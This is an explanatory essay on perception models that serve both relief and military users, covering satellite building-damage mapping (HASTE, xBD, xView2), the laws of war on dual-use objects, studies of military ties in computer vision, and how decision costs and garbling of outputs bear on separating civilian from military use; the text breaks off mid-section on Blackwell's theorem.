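# When one perception model serves both civilian and military users

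## How one model comes to have civilian and military users

A perception model is a trained computer system that takes images, video, audio or written posts and returns labels, boxes, outlines or scores as its output. Relief agencies use such models to find collapsed buildings in satellite pictures, social media companies use them to flag violent posts, and armed forces use them to pick out possible targets. For a photograph of a town, one line of output might read "building, destroyed, score 0.8". That line describes the building and contains no information about who will read it or what they will do next, so the same model can gain both civilian and military users without being changed.

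A damage map marks each building in an area as intact or damaged. Relief planners use it after an earthquake to decide where to send rescue teams and how much shelter to prepare. A strike planner could use the same kind of map after an air raid for battle damage assessment (BDA), the military estimate of what an attack destroyed, which helps determine whether to attack again. This assessment is the last stage of targeting, the process in which a military chooses an object, checks it, attacks it and assesses the result. Researchers who map disasters use the same abbreviation for "building damage assessment".

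### From the satellite to the person who acts

After earthquakes struck the Venezuelan coast in June 2026, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the company's philanthropic research group, mapped the damage around La Guaira. It used HASTE, a web platform that lets analysts who cannot program turn a satellite image into a damage map. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform works.

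The first step is to capture satellite images. For La Guaira, the lab used five scenes covering about 210 square kilometres in total, from the commercial satellite firms Planet, Vantor (formerly Maxar) and BlackSky. Optical satellites cannot photograph through cloud, so the weather can delay every later step. Fortune (2025) reported that after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, staff at the same lab waited for the clouds over Mandalay to move, then a few more hours for a Planet satellite to take its pictures.

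The image then goes through a backbone, the large part of a model that turns any picture into general numerical features. One backbone that HASTE supports is DINOv2, which Meta trained on a huge collection of images without human labels. The software lays existing building outlines over the scene and averages the features inside each one. This gives each building a list of numbers, called its embedding, and buildings that look alike get similar embeddings. This step involves no information about damage, relief or war.

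Damage enters with the head, a small added part that turns the backbone's features into answers for one task. In HASTE the analyst clicks on a few buildings and marks each as intact or damaged, and the web browser fits a very simple head, a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the building's embedding, w holds one weight for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that buildings marked damaged score close to 1 and those marked intact score close to 0. The tool needs only three labelled buildings to start, and it refits within seconds as the analyst labels more. It then scores every other building in the scene.

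The score is the model's estimated probability that a building is damaged. Each user picks a threshold and acts on the buildings that score above it. A rescue coordinator with teams to spare might visit every building above 0.3, while an engineer planning demolitions might consider only those above 0.9. Both can use the same file, and neither has to tell the model's developer which threshold they chose.

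For La Guaira, the lab used a slower method that HASTE also offers. It trained a small network on each scene to classify every pixel, then calculated the share of each building's pixels that the network labeled as damaged. This again gives one number per building on the same kind of map. Of about 72,000 buildings, the lab flagged 8,400 as damaged and marked 3,000 as unknown because clouds hid them.

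Analysts normally check such a map before anyone acts on it. According to UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, an expert corrects the output of SKAI, a damage model from Google Research and the UN, then posts the map to ReliefWeb, the Humanitarian Data Exchange and the website of UNOSAT, the UN's satellite analysis centre. Microsoft's lab also releases its damage maps openly through the Humanitarian Data Exchange. Once a map is released, the model's builder cannot control who downloads it.

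Damage maps existed before automation. The European Union's Copernicus emergency service already publishes them within a few hours of getting images, and human experts still draw most of them by eye, as Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. A model can make the maps faster and cover several disasters at once. An army with its own image analysts therefore gains less from a public damage model than an armed group with none.

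Errors in a damage map harm civilian and military users in different ways. Robinson and colleagues, an independent team, compared the Microsoft lab's map of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey with the actual condition of health facilities there. They found that the map correctly identified 94% of the undamaged facilities but only 43% of the damaged ones. A relief planner who relied on it would have sent nobody to some damaged clinics. In a war, a strike planner relying on a map with the same error would mistake a damaged building for an undamaged one and might order a second strike on it.

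### Dual use, and the "dual-use object"

A product is dual use when it can serve both civilian and military purposes. Patel and Bennett (2026), in *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War*, apply the term to goods, software and technologies, but object that it excuses sellers too easily because it suggests a neutral tool that happens to have a second use. In their view, companies build a general system for seeing and sorting, sell it to everyone, including armies, and point to their humanitarian customers when critics complain. Their evidence, largely contracts and partnerships, shows that the same firms serve both markets, but it is weaker on whether the firms planned the aid work as cover.

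In research, "dual use" means something different. Biologists and their funders call research dual-use when it has a legitimate aim but yields results that someone, whether or not in a military, could misuse to cause serious harm. A study of what makes a virus spread more easily is an example. For perception models, the two meanings do not always coincide. An army that lawfully uses a damage map is a military user, but whether it misuses the map is a separate question.

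In the laws of war, a "dual-use object" is a physical object, such as a bridge, a power station or a block of flats, that serves both soldiers and civilians, or that an attacker says does. The phrase has no formal legal status. Article 52 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets the legal test. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which no party may attack. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not serving military action.

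The law classifies an object as either civilian or a military objective. Once an object passes the test for a military objective, its remaining civilian uses do not preserve its civilian status, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) explains. Article 51 still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) argues that the informal "dual-use" label has done damage because it casts suspicion on places that civilians depend on and makes militaries more willing to strike them.

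In March 2017 the US-led coalition bombed a three-storey building near Raqqa, Syria, which it had identified as an intelligence headquarters and weapons store of the armed group ISIS. The building was a former boarding school that housed displaced families, and Human Rights Watch documented at least forty civilian deaths. A perception model that labelled the roof "building, intact" before the strike would have been correct, but the legality of the strike depended on who was inside and what they were doing there, which that label does not show.

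Armed forces can also use a model for purposes other than attack. They keep no-strike lists, which are registers of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that their own side must not hit. A model that finds hospitals could help keep such a list up to date. The supplier also has its own reason to care who its customers are. Two law professors at the US Military Academy, writing for the Lieber Institute, think that a data centre may become a military objective if it stores military intelligence or supplies the computing power for target identification.

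### Cheap adaptation and shared suppliers

The cost of building a good model for one narrow task long kept many potential users away. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, has lowered that cost, and adding a new head to an unchanged backbone is cheaper still. Robinson and colleagues tested this second method with small numbers of labels on xBD, a large public dataset of buildings before and after disasters. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen damaged building higher than a randomly chosen intact one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 1% of the available labels, a few dozen buildings per disaster, the best backbones reached 0.84. A conventional network trained on all the labels reached 0.88, which the new-head method matched with 5% of them. The experiments are preliminary, and xBD's images line up with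 its building outlines better than the images in a real emergency do, so results in the field are probably worse.

The method can find things other than buildings. The lab used the same workflow to find burned vehicles after the 2023 fires in Lahaina, Hawaii, so that officials could estimate the volume of debris, and to outline the flood after the dam failures in Derna, Libya. Only the label classes changed. Finding military vehicles would require different labels and sharp enough images, but no new technique. An open-vocabulary model, which finds whatever a user names in words instead of relying on a fixed label set, also removes much of the labelling. One early system from the same lab distinguished buildings from background with 93% accuracy without training for that task. It is still unclear whether such systems can reliably judge finer grades of damage.

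Techniques also move between war and disaster response. Microsoft's *News & features* page lists a Forbes headline about a damage model that the company tested in the Ukraine war and then used in the Hawaii wildfires, where organisations such as the Red Cross received its maps.

Civilian and military users also share image suppliers. All three firms whose images were used in the La Guaira map supply armed forces. According to the Lieber Institute, militaries routinely use such images to supplement government surveillance. SatNews (2026) reported that BlackSky won a multi-year defence contract abroad two months after the earthquakes. Planet runs a rapid response programme for disasters and, as Patel and Bennett note, won a NATO contract in 2025 for daily monitoring.

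A firm like Planet, which earns most of its revenue from defence and intelligence, has little commercial reason to make its products useless to armies. Planet announced revenue of $94 million for the first quarter of its 2026–27 financial year in *Delivered Record Quarterly Revenue of $94 Million, up 42% YoY*. Commercial customers brought in $17 million and civil governments $16 million, according to Alta Grove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026), which leaves about $61 million, or roughly two thirds, for defence and intelligence. Newsrooms buy from Planet too, though the company served them case by case during its hold on Middle East imagery in the spring of 2026. Its chief financial officer told investors that services for monitoring sites and shipping, first built for defence customers, were opening up commercial uses.

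### Where a builder could fix the purpose

A builder who wants a model to serve relief and not strikes can act on the labels, on the training or on access.

The label set is the list of classes that annotators marked and the model learned to tell apart. A narrow label set rules out some military uses but not others. For example, a model whose only classes are "intact" and "damaged" cannot label an object as a tank, but it can provide the labels that battle damage assessment requires.

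During training, a builder can leave out certain kinds of image or try to make the finished model hard to adapt to certain tasks. The HASTE results suggest why this is difficult. The general features that make it possible to train a damage detector with a few dozen labels would also make it possible to train something else with a few dozen different labels.

Control over who uses a model depends on where it runs. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run it on their own machines. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and customers send in images through accounts that the provider can check, limit or close. Deployment gating means using rules or technical checks to decide who may use a model or its output, where and for what. A use restriction is a licence or contract clause that forbids certain purposes, such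 as military ones. It can accompany either kind of release, but a builder who has published the weights has few ways to detect a breach. Gating the model also doesn't control who uses a map that an aid agency has already posted online.

The decisions come in a rough order. The builder first has to find out who will act on the output, and then whether the civilian and military uses depend on different facts, so that the model can serve one without serving the other. For example, district totals of damaged houses may be enough to plan tent deliveries but nearly worthless for judging a single strike. If the uses can be separated, the builder can do it through the choice of labels and limits on training. If they can't, more depends on whether the builder releases the weights or hosts the model, and whether it delays, coarsens or withholds images and detections. A social media platform makes a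 similar decision about access when it chooses who receives a content classifier's flags. Export controls, military exemptions in AI law and research review set limits from outside. Together, these decisions and limits determine what the builder can fix in advance and what has to be left to contracts, law and the people who use the map.

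## Finding out who will act on the output

Before releasing a perception model, a builder can list who is likely to act on its output. For each user, the list should include the decision they would take, how soon they need the output, and who would suffer if the output is wrong. An organisation's name is not enough, because one organisation may take very different kinds of decision. For example, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) helps firefighters get satellite images of burned towns and also buys imagery for intelligence work.

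The list should include uses that the builder does not intend but could foresee. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the ethics of disaster technology, notes that a flood map may later support border surveillance and that a category meant for rescue work may become an indicator of a security threat. One of its examples is "vulnerability assessment", which has a different purpose for people in a disaster area than for enemy targets.

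### A list for a building-damage model

For a model like the one that mapped La Guaira, the list might look like this:

| Who acts | Decision | How soon they need the map | Who suffers from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue coordinator | Which streets to search first | Within hours | People trapped in a building marked intact |
| Emergency manager | Whether to declare an emergency, and where to send shelter and money | One to five days | Households in a district with too few buildings marked damaged |
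| Health planner | Which clinics to replace | Days to weeks | Patients of a damaged clinic marked intact |
| Human rights monitor or reporter | Whether to publish a finding of destruction | Weeks to months | Residents whose losses go unrecorded, or a party that takes the blame wrongly |
| Engineer at a military base | Which of the base's own buildings to repair after a storm | Days | People who work in those buildings |
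| Strike planner | Whether to attack a building again | Before the next attack, perhaps within hours | People in or near the building |
| Armed group without image analysts | Whether its fire hit the target | Hours to days | Civilians near the target |

The timings for relief work follow published practice. Californian responders have 24 to 48 hours after a wildfire to find out which buildings are damaged and how badly, according to the machine-learning researcher Ritwik Gupta in *Detecting Change With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article from AFCEA, an association for military communications staff. The EU's Copernicus Emergency Management Service (2025) takes 24 to 48 hours on average from request to delivery, and five days at most. Once it has an image, it needs two hours for a first estimate and ten for a map that grades the damage. Ground surveys of health facilities often take weeks,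 according to the research group CrisisReady (2025). The timings for the strike planner and the armed group are inferences from the purpose of battle damage assessment. If they are right, a rescue coordinator and a strike planner need the map about equally fast.

The person who runs the model is often not the person who acts. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes an exercise that year in which seven teams photographed disaster areas with small drones. A data manager ran the model on the pictures, trained staff reviewed the results, and emergency managers got them from a shared folder. A builder who listed only the account holder would have missed everyone who made a decision. The model graded only buildings and roads already on file, so a family's house would not have appeared on the map if it was missing from the records.

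Errors also depend on the kind of image. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) compares damage labels that people gave to the same buildings from drone and satellite images. The labels disagreed for more than 29% of buildings. The paper recommends telling decision makers how far labels drawn from images may differ from an inspection on the ground, which the builder can do only if it knows who the decision makers are.

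Some builders don't restrict who can use their tools. In *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) present two public dashboards that estimate building damage from satellite radar. They made the tool for humanitarian organisations, but anyone, including staff of either army, can open the dashboards and adjust the confidence level. Copernicus is stricter, and only authorised users can request a map. According to *Copernicus Emergency Management Service (EMS)*, a guide from UN-SPIDER, the UN's programme on space data for disasters, requests also should not concern a conflict that involves EU military operations.

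### xBD and the xView2 contest

The history of xBD, the dataset of buildings before and after disasters, shows that defence bodies can help make civilian models. This answers builders who might object that the military entries are speculative. Researchers still treat xBD as the standard benchmark for building damage, as *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026) does.

*xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019) contains 22,068 satellite images of 19 disasters, including the 2017 Mexico City earthquake and Hurricane Harvey. The images cover 45,362 square kilometres and include 850,736 building annotations. The counts for the damage levels add up to 425,368, exactly half of that, so the larger figure probably includes each building twice, once before the disaster and once after.

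Annotators outlined each building on the image from before the disaster. They then laid the outlines over the later image and rated the damage. Agencies had no common scale for this. The one that FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, used was mainly for hurricanes and earthquakes, while California's fire service had another for burned houses. Many analysts marked buildings only as damaged or undamaged, because they lacked the time for more. The team therefore wrote the Joint Damage Scale with FEMA, NASA, the fire service and the California Air National Guard. It has four levels:

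- 0: no damage
- 1: minor damage
- 2: major damage
- 3: destroyed

Gupta and colleagues warn that the scale is not an authoritative rating and cannot be as precise as an in-person inspection. Experts from the Guard, NASA and FEMA checked random samples of the labels and corrected the 2–3% they found to be wrong.

About three quarters of the buildings are undamaged, so a model that answered "no damage" every time would be right about 75% of the time. The team instead scored models with F1, which combines precision P (the share of buildings given a label that deserve it) and recall R (the share of buildings deserving a label that get it):

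F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The team's own starter model had an F1 score of 0.47 for "destroyed". About half of the buildings it marked as destroyed were not (precision 0.51), and it missed more than half of those that were (recall 0.43). It correctly identified fewer than 0.5% of buildings with "major damage", labeling most of them "minor damage". The team published the model as a baseline for others to beat, and later models did much better.

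The stated purpose of xBD was humanitarian assistance and disaster recovery. Two of its nine authors worked for the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the US Department of Defense office that looks for useful commercial technology. Most of the others worked at Carnegie Mellon University, several of them at its Software Engineering Institute, which the department funds under a contract that also paid for this work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) helped to release some of the images. Another author came from CrowdAI, which built the labelling tool. According to CrowdAI's *Defense Solutions*, the firm offers defence customers automated analysis of images and video.

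The Pentagon also had its own interest in disaster relief. Hurricane Michael wrecked buildings at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, and the National Guard and the Marines are often among the first to arrive after a disaster. So a military user on the list may be repairing roofs or clearing roads.

In 2019 the DIU built a public contest, xView2, on the dataset. The Department of Defense's *Eye In the Sky*, its announcement, set out a prize fund of $150,000 and three ways to enter. Ackerman, in *U.S. Military, Looking to Automate Post-Disaster Damage Recognition, Seeks a Winning Formula*, gives the top prize for each:

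| Track | What the team gave up | Top prize |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Released its code under a permissive licence | $25,000 |
| Government purpose | Gave the government a non-exclusive licence to use the code | $38,000 |
| Evaluation only | Let the DIU test the model and kept all other rights | $3,000 |

A team on the open-source track could also win the government-purpose prize, so teams could win the most money by sharing their code widely. A permissive licence lets anyone use the code for almost anything, and the DIU can't control how they use it. Winners of any cash prize also became eligible for further work with the department. The announcement gave disaster recovery as the purpose of the government-purpose entries.

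The contest ended in January 2020 with about 2,000 submissions from 20 countries. Gupta's team took the most accurate model, which placed first, and the fastest, which placed fifth, and spent eight months turning them into a working prototype. That autumn they ran it for Californian officials during the wildfires and for FEMA after hurricanes Laura, Delta and Zeta.

According to Planet, the DIU was also a partner, with Microsoft, Maxar and the University of California, Berkeley, in mapping damage for Turkey's disaster agency after the February 2023 earthquakes. In *Turkey Earthquake Report*, Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023) estimated that 3,849 buildings in four cities were damaged or destroyed. In a February 2023 MIT Technology Review article, reposted by the disaster-information service IKCEST, Gupta said xView2 was up to 85 or 90% accurate. But the model cannot detect damage to the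 sides of a building, and Gupta said first responders were slow to trust it.

These published accounts of xView2 in use all concern fires, storms and earthquakes, and none describes anyone using it to assess a strike. The end users also included UNOSAT and the NGA, an intelligence agency, but that doesn't show what the NGA's analysts did with the model.

People who study war damage also start from disaster research. According to *Open Access Battle Damage Detection* (2024), xBD has no equivalent for conflict, partly because war damage builds up over months or years across a wide area, while a disaster usually happens once. Risso, Goffi and colleagues tested disaster-damage models on images of Mariupol, the Ukrainian city that Russian forces besieged in 2022, in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024).

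### A query about battle damage

In 2022 someone asked the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a research service of the US Department of Defense, what machine-learning research existed on detecting battle damage from satellite images. DSIAC's reply did not name the inquirer, who wanted to develop tools that automatically assess damage to buildings. DSIAC answers these questions for free and spends at most four hours researching each one.

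Knight (2022), in *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images*, found little research on war damage itself. The main study, by Mueller and colleagues, traced destruction in Syrian cities. Almost everything else came from civilian research. Under the heading "Detecting Battle Damage", Knight summarised a Google team's model of damage from the 2010 Haiti earthquake. The model worked best when it compared images from before and after the earthquake, and the team could adapt it to a new region with a small set of local examples. Knight also covered a University of Washington classifier for buildings hit by Hurricane Harvey, a Berkeley system that estimates housing and poverty from satellite data, and the xView2 contest.

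Knight said openly that the disaster research was there so that someone could "hopefully" apply it to battle damage later. In the same passage, Knight wrote that the shortage of data on destroyed buildings holds back relief work, human rights monitoring and battle damage assessment. A single classifier would help with all three.

The reply is only a short literature review, and it doesn't show that the inquirer built anything or that any unit adopted a model it lists. It does show how easily a military reader can find civilian work. Publishing was enough to put the Hurricane Harvey researchers' method in front of someone working on strikes, and they did not have to sell or send anything to the Pentagon. A builder who publishes can therefore put "defence analyst searching the literature" on the list without knowing any such person.

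### Papers, patents and sponsors

Two recent studies tried to measure how close computer vision, the field that produces perception models, is to surveillance and military work. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Nature, 2025), Kalluri, Birhane and colleagues linked papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings, between 1990 and 2020 to the patents that cite them. They covered more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to Nature Asia's press release (2025). The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, such as their faces, their everyday activities, or the homes and streets they use.

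Birhane described the result as "pervasive and normalised surveillance" in a news agency story carried by LatestLY (2025). The figures support a narrower claim, that the field mostly studies people and that inventors who want to watch people cite it. A patent shows that someone claimed an invention, but a company may never build it. The conference also grew a lot over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers may be a much smaller rise in their share. Extracting data about people also includes work such as helping a car avoid pedestrians. Surveillance customers include police forces and shops, so the study is weaker evidence about armies, and weaker still about models that detect only buildings.

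Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, looked at conference sponsors instead. They collected the sponsor lists of CVPR and the field's two other leading conferences from 2004 to 2024, where these were still online. Removing duplicates and sponsors such as universities and publishers left 469 companies and research institutes. For each one, they checked its website, searched the web for its name together with words such as "military", and looked it up in six databases of arms and surveillance companies.

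They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29%) and only surveillance ties for 70 (15%). About a third of these companies did not advertise the connection. Military sponsors made up more than 78% of CVPR's small group of sponsors from 2009 to 2011, and their share fell later only because many other companies joined. Firms that collect and label data had one of the highest rates of ties, at 79%. The group may be very small, since that percentage matches 11 firms out of 14, but CrowdAI's part in xBD fits the pattern.

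The method has several weaknesses. One author did most of the classifying, although the other reviewed the surveillance labels. A documented military tie anywhere in a company counts for the whole company, so a conglomerate with one defence division is classified the same way as an arms maker. The authors acknowledge that they relied mostly on English sources, which may help explain why they found military ties for 38% of American sponsors but only 9% of Chinese ones. They give no rate for technology companies in general, so it is hard to tell whether 44% is unusual. Any secret contracts would make the true figure higher.

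Both studies give a builder reason to include surveillance and military users on the list by default, but neither a patent citation nor a sponsor's logo proves that anyone used a particular model in war. Garcia and Katirai say that their data cannot establish a causal link between sponsorship and a specific military use. Judging how likely those users are for a particular model takes more specific evidence, such as a funder, a contract, a licence or a customer.

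### One firm's algorithms in a battle and a wildfire

*Remote Sensing and Computer Vision Algorithms at Scale* (2019), a master's thesis at San Francisco State University, applied algorithms and data from Orbital Insight, a Californian company that analyses satellite images, to three cases. The first was the "patterns of life" around the battle of Marawi, the Philippine city where government forces fought Islamist militants for five months in 2017. This was a defence use, in the terms of the thesis title. The second was detecting different types of aircraft as a warning of military activity. The third was mapping land cover for the Camp Fire, the wildfire that destroyed the Californian town of Paradise in 2018.

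The student used a car detector, an aircraft detector and a land-cover classifier. The thesis therefore shows one company's image pipeline and computing power serving both civilian and military users, with a different algorithm for each question, rather than one model serving both. Orbital Insight also had civilian customers in mind. *State of Play* (2018), its slides for a UN telecommunications event, presents maps of land use and road networks as useful to people who study cities and the environment.

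The thesis was an academic exercise, finished well after the fighting in Marawi had ended. It describes what analysts could do but does not record any commander acting on the results. It also leaves finer testing of the algorithms' accuracy to future work, so a builder cannot use it to work out how often a real user would have been misled. Still, a builder in Orbital Insight's position could easily have filled in the military rows of the list, because the company knew which of its algorithms the thesis was using and on which battle.

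### Sales strategy or general property

Military users turn up often, but Patel and Bennett reject the conclusion that dual use is simply a property of general tools and that nobody is responsible for it. Their main example of dual use as a sales strategy is Palantir, whose software combines data from many sources. The World Food Programme, the UN's food agency, announced a partnership with Palantir in 2019 to make its deliveries more efficient. Patel and Bennett also cite a March 2026 Reuters report that the Pentagon would give Palantir's Maven system stable long-term funding. Maven analyses battlefield data to find possible targets and has supported thousands of strikes. It grew out of a Pentagon project, begun in 2017, to detect objects in drone video.

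Here too, there is no evidence that the company planned the aid work as cover. The closest is a set of Google emails, leaked in 2018, which Garcia and Katirai cite as evidence that staff tried to hide the company's part in Maven. Hiding military work is different from using relief work as a cover for it.

There is also good evidence for the opposite view, and some of it comes up when Garcia and Katirai, who are critical of the field, discuss landmines. NATO has funded research that uses drones and image analysis to find buried mines, in one case by spotting honeybees trained to gather where there are traces of explosive. Mines killed or injured 6,279 people in 2024, 90% of them civilians. The same system could clear a path for an advancing army, and it would be hard to build one that worked only for civilians.

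Each view seems right about some builders. The researchers who classified hurricane damage had no documented military customer, and calling their work a sales strategy would be wrong. But defence staff helped write xBD, the Pentagon paid for it, and the DIU offered a larger prize for a government licence than for open code. Building damage looks much the same after a bomb and after an earthquake, but people still decide who pays for the model and on what terms. A builder who says only that all general tools are dual use leaves out those decisions.

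Patel and Bennett also point to a harm that should be considered whichever view is right. Relief workers depend on the trust of armed groups and of the people they help. If survivors cannot tell whether a drone has come to survey the damage or to attack, aid staff and civilians are at risk even when the damage map is accurate.

Their main remedy is to require a vendor that sells the same family of products to armed forces, intelligence agencies or police to say so before an aid agency signs. The buyer could then easily fill in several rows of its list without relying on journalists. Disclosure might not have changed the World Food Programme's decision, since critics raised Palantir's intelligence work as soon as the partnership became public. The requirement also covers only a vendor's own customers, so nobody would have to disclose anything when an analyst downloads one of the winning xView2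 models, which the DIU put online for anyone to use.

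## Testing whether the two uses can be separated

A builder that has listed its likely users can check whether the civilian and military ones need the same information. If they do, blurring the output to hinder an army also hinders relief teams. Decision theory and information theory make this test precise. Researchers have also measured how well models detect war damage in Syria and Ukraine.

### How costs set the threshold

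A damage model's scores are calibrated if they match reality on average, so that about 80% of the buildings scored 0.8 really are damaged. These scores don't depend on what they will be used for, but the right threshold for treating a building as damaged depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the user.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold from expected costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, which here means acting on an undamaged building, and C_FN the cost of a miss. For simplicity, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a building's score is p, acting on it costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and ignoring it costs p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as ignoring it when

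(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. For a rescue coordinator, missing a collapsed building might be nine times as bad as sending a team to an intact one. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so the team should search even a building with a 90% chance of being intact. For a user who finds a false alarm nineteen times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

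Some models return only "damaged" or "intact". Their builders have chosen one score threshold for all users, usually 0.5, which suits only users who consider missing real damage as bad as reporting damage that isn't there.

A score calibrated in one place may be wrong in another where the rate of damage differs. Elkan also showed how to correct for this. Suppose a builder trained a model on equal numbers of damaged and intact buildings, and it gives a building a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In a city where 5% of buildings are damaged, the odds before anyone looks at an image are 1 to 19. Multiplying the two gives 9 to 19, so the true probability is about 32%. The correction assumes that damaged buildings look the same in both places, and that intact ones do too. Anyone who can estimate the local rate can make this correction. A builder who published badly calibrated scores to frustrate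 an army would therefore mostly frustrate users who did not know how to correct them.

### Rare damage and false alarms

Suppose 500 of a town's 10,000 buildings are damaged. The table compares two thresholds for the same model. The false-positive rate is the share of intact buildings that the model flags as damaged.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |
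| Damaged buildings flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Intact buildings flagged | 475 | about 48 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 46% | 81% |
| Damaged buildings missed | 100 | 300 |

A 5% false-positive rate sounds low, but 5% of 9,500 intact buildings is 475, more than the 400 damaged ones that the model finds.

The low threshold is still good enough for a relief survey. Teams visit 875 buildings instead of 10,000 and find 400 of the 500 damaged ones, and a visit to an intact building wastes a little time. If a miss counts as much as nine false alarms, the low threshold's errors total 475 + 9 × 100 = 1,375. The total would be 9,500 for visiting every building, 4,500 for visiting none, and about 2,750 for the high threshold, which misses 300 damaged buildings.

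A user who considers a false alarm nineteen times as bad as a miss, however, does better to ignore the model than to use either threshold. The total loss is 500 units if the user never acts, about 1,200 with the high threshold and 9,125 with the low one. Acting on an alert is worthwhile for this user only if the alert has more than a 95% chance of being right, and that chance is 81% at the high threshold and 46% at the low one.

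A strike planner would use a damage map for the opposite purpose, to find buildings that are still standing after an attack. Damage is common among buildings an army has already hit, so suppose 70 out of 100 are damaged. With the low threshold, the model marks about 43 of the 100 as intact, and 67% of those 43 are intact. With the high threshold, it marks about 72 as intact, but only 42% of those are. A planner who attacked again based on the map alone would often hit a building that was already damaged, where rescuers might be at work.

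Better accuracy wouldn't be enough to justify an attack, because a damage score doesn't show whether a building is a military objective. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. The formula for weighing errors cannot replace that rule, since a planner may not attack a civilian object however little weight they give to the mistake.

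### War damage in six Syrian cities

*Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning* (Mueller, Groeger and colleagues, 2021), a study of the Syrian civil war, shows how much the rarity of damage affects accuracy in practice. It used 64 satellite images of Aleppo, Daraa, Deir ez-Zor, Hama, Homs and Raqqa, along with an early image of each city for comparison. The images came from Google Earth, at about 50 centimetres per pixel. Cutting them into squares about 32 metres wide gave about 3 million observations.

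The labels came from UNOSAT, whose analysts had marked destroyed buildings by eye on only two to four dates per city, far fewer than the number of images. To fill the gaps, the team assumed that nobody rebuilt during the war. A square destroyed on one date then counted as destroyed on every later date, and a square intact on one date counted as intact on every earlier one. This produced about 2.26 million labelled observations, of which 2.26% showed destruction. The team left out UNOSAT's milder grades of damage because they weren't always visible in the images.

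A neural network first compares each square with the same square in the early image and gives it a score. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then revises the score using the scores of neighbouring squares and of the same square on earlier and later dates. This helps because destruction clusters in space and lasts over time. The team trained on 70% of the locations and tested on the other 30%. The test locations were in the same six cities, so the results do not show how the model would perform in another country.

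The team measured average precision, the share of alerts that are right, averaged over different levels of recall. The neural network scored 0.86 on a test set with equal numbers of destroyed and other squares, but 0.24 at the real proportions. Adding the neighbouring squares raised this to 0.29, and adding the other dates raised it to 0.43. Many earlier studies had reported accuracy only on balanced samples. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show destruction. If a model flagged 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest, fewer than 6% of its alerts would be right, compared with 86% on a balanced sample.

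*Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, breaks the results down by city. Its overall figures differ slightly from the published ones. Average precision was 0.12 in Daraa, where about 1% of the squares were destroyed, and 0.56 in Homs, where about 8% were. Hama had less destruction than Homs but scored 0.68, so other differences between cities also matter. The team recommended that people check the alerts, especially in places with little damage.

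The rarity of damage is a bigger problem for civilian users than for a strike planner. A human rights monitor scanning a whole city has to sort through all the false alarms, while an army that knows where its bombs fell needs to check only those addresses, where damage is likely. But the monitor can wait for later images. Much of the gain from the second stage came from comparing images from different dates, and a planner who needs an answer tonight doesn't have the later ones.

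The Syrian study also shows that a model can work on military sites that are missing from its labels. UNOSAT had not labeled parts of Aleppo that contained non-civilian buildings, so the team could not train on them, but it tested the finished model there. In one of these areas, Ramouse, the scores rose sharply between June and September 2016, and the images showed heavy destruction over the same period. The team also compared the scores with 528 recorded bombings in Aleppo and found that the scores rose where bombs had fallen. The team was checking its method, but an army could make the same comparison to judge its own strikes.

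### Blackwell's theorem

A builder can deliberately degrade a model's output, for example by rounding scores, merging labels or adding random errors. In the 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about what this can achieve. One source of information is a garbling of another if it can be produced from the other alone by applying a fixed rule, which may involve chance. For example, randomly flipping 10% of a map's labels produces a garbling of the original map.

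*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as three equivalent conditions:

- The degraded source is a garbling of the original.
- Every strategy that a user could follow with the degraded source is also possible with the original.
- Every user does at least as well with the original, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever their mistakes cost.

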